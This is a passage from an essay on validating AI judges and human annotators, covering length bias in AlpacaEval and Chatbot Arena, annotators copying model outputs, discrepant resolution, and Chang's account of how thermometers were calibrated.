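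Dubois and colleagues tested whether the new score was better by comparing it with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, which they call a "silver standard". The rank correlation with Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

But the voters may favor length too. A few months later, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that length was the dominant style factor in the votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headers and bold text. Dubois and colleagues had themselves warned that the votes probably contained biases.

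Removing a judge's preference for length can improve its match with voters who share that preference, if the judge's preference is strong enough. Suppose, as a simple model, that voters add 0.25 to the log-odds of a longer answer and the judge adds 0.60. Removing all of the judge's preference reduces the gap between them from 0.35 to 0.25. If the judge had added only 0.40, the same correction would have widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.25.

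In this model, the match improves only if the judge weights length more than twice as heavily as the voters do. The higher correlation is therefore evidence that the judge overvalued length relative to people, but not that people value length correctly.

LMSYS then added length and formatting to the formula behind Chatbot Arena's own rankings. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It also acknowledges that longer answers may really be better, for example when they explain the reasoning behind a solution.

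Other groups have chosen different features to remove. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emotional tone and emojis to the list. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time. In August 2025, LMArena returned to uncorrected scores for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

If someone validated the corrected votes by their agreement with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the reasoning would be circular. Each correction would be used to support the other, although both assume that length shouldn't count.

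### Overruling the people who validated the judge

Developers usually validate an AI judge by collecting several human ratings for each item and combining them into a gold label. They then treat high agreement with these labels as a sign that the judge performs well, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains. Some developers go on to use the judge to find bad human ratings.

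Suppose a judge matches the gold labels on 900 of 1,000 items. During validation, the 100 mismatches count as the judge's errors. If the developer then uses the judge to audit annotators on similar items, about 100 mismatches per 1,000 will count as the annotators' errors, only because the developer now treats the judge as the reference.

This can still be legitimate if the validation labels are better than the labels under audit. For yes/no questions, a majority of five people who are each right 80 percent of the time is right about 94 percent of the time, if their errors are independent. A judge that closely matches such majorities could reasonably correct one person's mistake. But if the five share a preference for a confident tone, the majority labels will reflect it, and so will the labels of a judge that matches them.

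Using different people for validation and audit is safer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human coders' labels with those of AI models, and then with those of 165 crowdworkers in the US. The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, on both easier and harder tasks. The crowdworkers' agreement with the coders was consistently lower. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are less reliable than the models.

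That conclusion takes the coders' labels as the reference, so it doesn't show that the crowdworkers were wrong wherever they differed from the coders. Not all the disagreement among crowdworkers was careless, either. Two crowdworkers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree about a text if the coders had also disagreed about it than if the coders had been unanimous. Careless clicking would not depend on the text in this way. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to make it harder for the crowdworkers to get their labels from an AI model.

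### Annotators who ask a model

OpenAI's contractors review real conversations with ChatGPT by reading a user's prompt, summarizing what the user wants, and then rating and critiquing several replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). If a contractor asks ChatGPT which reply is best, the human opinion OpenAI paid for is really its own model's opinion.

Cox spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One described seeing it "all the time". Mercor, which hires such contractors, said its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes from the project anyone it catches using them. These accounts show that some contractors use AI, but not how common this is.

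Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had experience paying crowdworkers for written answers, and 44 had noticed responses from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. The paper cites an earlier study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform for online studies, admitted using a model to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 people who completed the 2026 survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

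Most of this evidence concerns writing, where a model may leave traces. Researchers who noticed AI use mentioned an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion most often. A choice between two answers has no style, so ratings that come from a model are harder to spot. According to the internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use detection software even for text, because it is unreliable. They instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and ask one another for advice, so they rely on their own consensus to decide whether the original consensus came from people.

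If annotators working alone agree with a model 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent of them start copying its verdicts, measured agreement rises to 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 60 = 72 percent. The model then appears 12 percentage points closer to human judgment, although it hasn't changed.

Schroeder and colleagues measured a similar effect when annotators openly received a model's suggestions. Groups of five labeled 200 quotations with or without suggestions, and a majority decided each label. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who saw no suggestions. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. When the suggestions came from Llama 3.1, that model's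 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, while those with GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The annotators with suggestions didn't work faster, but they were more confident in their answers.

The suggestions may instead have helped people notice themes they had overlooked, in which case 0.79 would be the fairer score. We can't tell from the rise alone which explanation is right, because copying and learning would both produce it.

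### Rechecking only the disputed cases

Medical researchers sometimes make this kind of mistake when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In a practice called *discrepant resolution*, they recheck only the patients on whom the two tests disagree, correct the older test's results, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. This saves money, but it leaves errors uncorrected when both tests give the same wrong result.

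The same thing can happen with a crowd and an AI judge. Suppose they label 100 items yes or no and disagree on 20. Experts check those 20 and find that the crowd was wrong on 12 and the judge on 8. Nobody checks the other 80, including 8 that both got wrong.

| | Items | Crowd wrong | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree (checked) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Agree (not checked) | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| All items | 100 | 20 | 16 |

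The reported error rates are 12 percent for the crowd and 8 percent for the judge, while the real rates are 20 and 16 percent. The judge is still better by four points, because the shared errors add eight points to both rates. But the crowd seems to make 50 percent more mistakes than the judge, when it really makes 25 percent more.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against discrepant resolution. It gives an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the disease. The new test detects 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3 percent. The new test and the test it is compared with disagree on only 9 patients, but they agree on a wrong result for another 7, including 6 whose disease they both miss. After discrepant resolution, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8 percent.

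Agreement between the tests also appears to rise, from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. It can't fall, because the procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. FDA points out that even resolving the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. On average, coin flips would settle half of the 9 disagreements in the new test's favor and raise agreement to about 98 percent.

The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* likewise notes that experts typically advise against the method, but it is still used. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive cases "improved" to 95.3 percent after discrepant results were retested. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes an investigation of discrepancies, but leaves the original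 performance figures unchanged.

Audits of AI benchmarks can have the same gap. The review of MMLU's answer keys, for example, covered only the disputed questions.

The remedy is to also check some of the agreements against a reliable reference. If experts check a random 20 of the 80 agreed items and find 2 shared errors, the estimate for all 80 is 8, and the crowd's estimated error rate becomes 20 percent. A sample of 20 is too small to rely on. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, experts who checked 400 of the 8,000 agreements would estimate the share of all items that are shared errors, here 8 percent, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

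### Who seems biased depends on what we believe

We rarely suspect people who agree with us, so checking their judgments is unappealing. This fits Kelly's point that our own views influence whom we call biased. A developer who believes good answers are short will see annotators who choose long ones as biased and those who choose short ones as careful. If the developer then gives more weight to the annotators who choose short answers, the data will support the developer's belief. A developer who starts with the opposite belief can confirm it in the same way.

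Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Kelly's rather gloomy conclusion that "the rich get richer" and "the poor get poorer". People with accurate views tend to be good at recognizing reliable sources, which makes their views more accurate, while people with biased views tend to trust the wrong sources and become more biased. It is hard to know which group we are in because of the *bias blind spot*, our tendency to notice other people's biases and miss our own.

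Suppose two developers accuse each other of bias about length. Kelly argues that it may matter which of them is in fact unbiased, since that person is generally in a better position to resist the other's challenge. The reviewer disagrees, using the example of Truenorth, who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence of having one. Blindfolded at a party, Truenorth correctly points north ten times, but nobody tells Truenorth the results. According to the reviewer, Truenorth has no more reason for confidence than someone who guesses correctly.

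The reviewer seems right about what a developer can claim in public. A developer who happens to be right about length, but has consulted only annotators who share that opinion, can't give anyone else a reason to believe it. The example also suggests that the missing evidence is the results. If someone told Truenorth the results, ten correct answers would be excellent evidence.

### How thermometers improved without a known temperature

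Many human judgments have no independent answer to check them against. Some reasoning about them may still be useful, since the measurement of temperature began in the same position, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

To check a thermometer, we need to know the real temperature, but we find that out with a thermometer. Early investigators started from the feeling of hot and cold. They trusted simple instruments that showed changes in heat without numbers, because these mostly agreed with that feeling. Later they trusted the instruments more than the feeling. If we put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. An instrument gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, and we can then see that the hands disagree because each is responding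 to a change.

A numerical scale raised the problem again. Mercury and alcohol thermometers can be marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but they disagree in between because the liquids expand differently. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would already need to know the temperature.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without already knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is reliable, instruments of that type should agree with one another even when they are built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when the air inside them differed in density, so Regnault preferred them. Physicists later used gas thermometers to work out how far those same thermometers departed from a new theoretical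 scale, and corrected them.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage uses a standard that people know to be imperfect to build a better one, which can then correct the first. The process is circular in that each stage rests only on earlier ones, but its results were not guaranteed. Air thermometers could have failed Regnault's test, as mercury ones did.

Ethics has a similar method, *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We compare our general principles with our judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. For example, a developer might tell annotators to mark down long answers. The developer then sees a long answer that lists every dangerous interaction for a medicine, and is sure that it deserves a high score. The developer changes the rule to "mark down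 repetition", and may revise it again after the next difficult case.

Critics object that people can also make their prejudices consistent. Defenders usually reply that we should consider rival theories and facts about how people live, as well as our own principles and cases. This makes a prejudice more likely to conflict with something, but careful people may still reach different conclusions. Two developers may both be reasonable if they reach different, stable views of what a helpful answer is, but if they disagree about how many answers contain factual errors, at least one is wrong.

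The comparison with temperature also has a limit. Thermometers could converge because they were measuring the same physical quantity. Annotators who judge "helpfulness" may be responding to several qualities at once, and iteration will not turn these into one.

### Three tests for a harmless loop

The history of the thermometer suggests three tests. The first is whether the circular reasoning includes a check with a different source of error. The second is whether it yields a prediction that could fail, as Regnault's did. The third is whether people who start from different assumptions reach the same result.

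A simple formula shows why the third test needs the first. Suppose two developers estimate how many points of annotators' preference for long answers are bias. In each round they combine their previous estimate with new evidence:

new estimate = a × old estimate + (1 − a) × evidence

If a, the weight on the previous estimate, is 1/2 and the evidence points to 30, a developer who starts at 70 moves to 50, 40 and 35. One who starts at 10 moves to 20, 25 and 27.5. Their starting points matter less with each update. If a is 1, the evidence has no effect and both keep their original estimates. But if the evidence points to 30 only because it shares the annotators' bias, both will still converge on 30, so their convergence doesn't show that 30 is correct.

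**Screening by agreement** passes the first test if some check questions have answers from outside the crowd, especially questions that most people get wrong. It also makes a prediction that could fail, which is that annotators who pass should be more accurate on new questions with known answers than those who don't. For the third test, a developer could make an answer key from each of two different groups and see whether the same people pass with both. The same people may not pass, since Mishra and colleagues found that changing the reference changed which raters looked worst.

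The evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval goes beyond its match with human votes, because Dubois and colleagues also tested it without them. When they asked models to answer either concisely or in detail, the baseline model's original score ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its corrected score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6. They also tried to game the metric by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The altered set of answers won 3.7 percent of the time on the original score but 25.9 percent on a simple version of the corrected one. A change to the formula lowered the latter figure to 12.2.

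These are real tests, and the simple version failed one of them. They support the claim that the corrected score is harder to manipulate through length, but they don't establish how much length should count, since a concise answer may leave out something useful. To establish that, a researcher would have to randomly vary the length of answers while keeping their content the same, and measure whether users are better off. LMSYS has proposed randomized trials of length, which could form part of such a test.

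An AI judge that corrects people resembles the early instruments that overruled the sense of touch. Those instruments earned trust partly because different designs agreed. Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence because, as Kohli found, they share many errors. A developer should therefore send experts samples of both the cases where the judge overrules people and the cases where it agrees with them. Another test is to show annotators the evidence for a factual error they supposedly missed. If the judge is right, most of them should change their answer.

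**Annotators who consult a model** fail the first test if they are rating that model or a closely related one, because their ratings, meant as a separate check, then contain the model's errors. They can also pass the third test merely because they copied the same model and so agree with each other. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a control group that saw no suggestions, which let them detect the rise from 0.47 to 0.79.

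Their design also suggests a way to tell copying from learning. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 score of 0.62. If suggestions help people see what is in a text, annotators who saw GPT-4's labels should agree with those who saw Llama's more closely than the two models agree with each other. If people mostly copy, the two groups should differ about as much as the models do.
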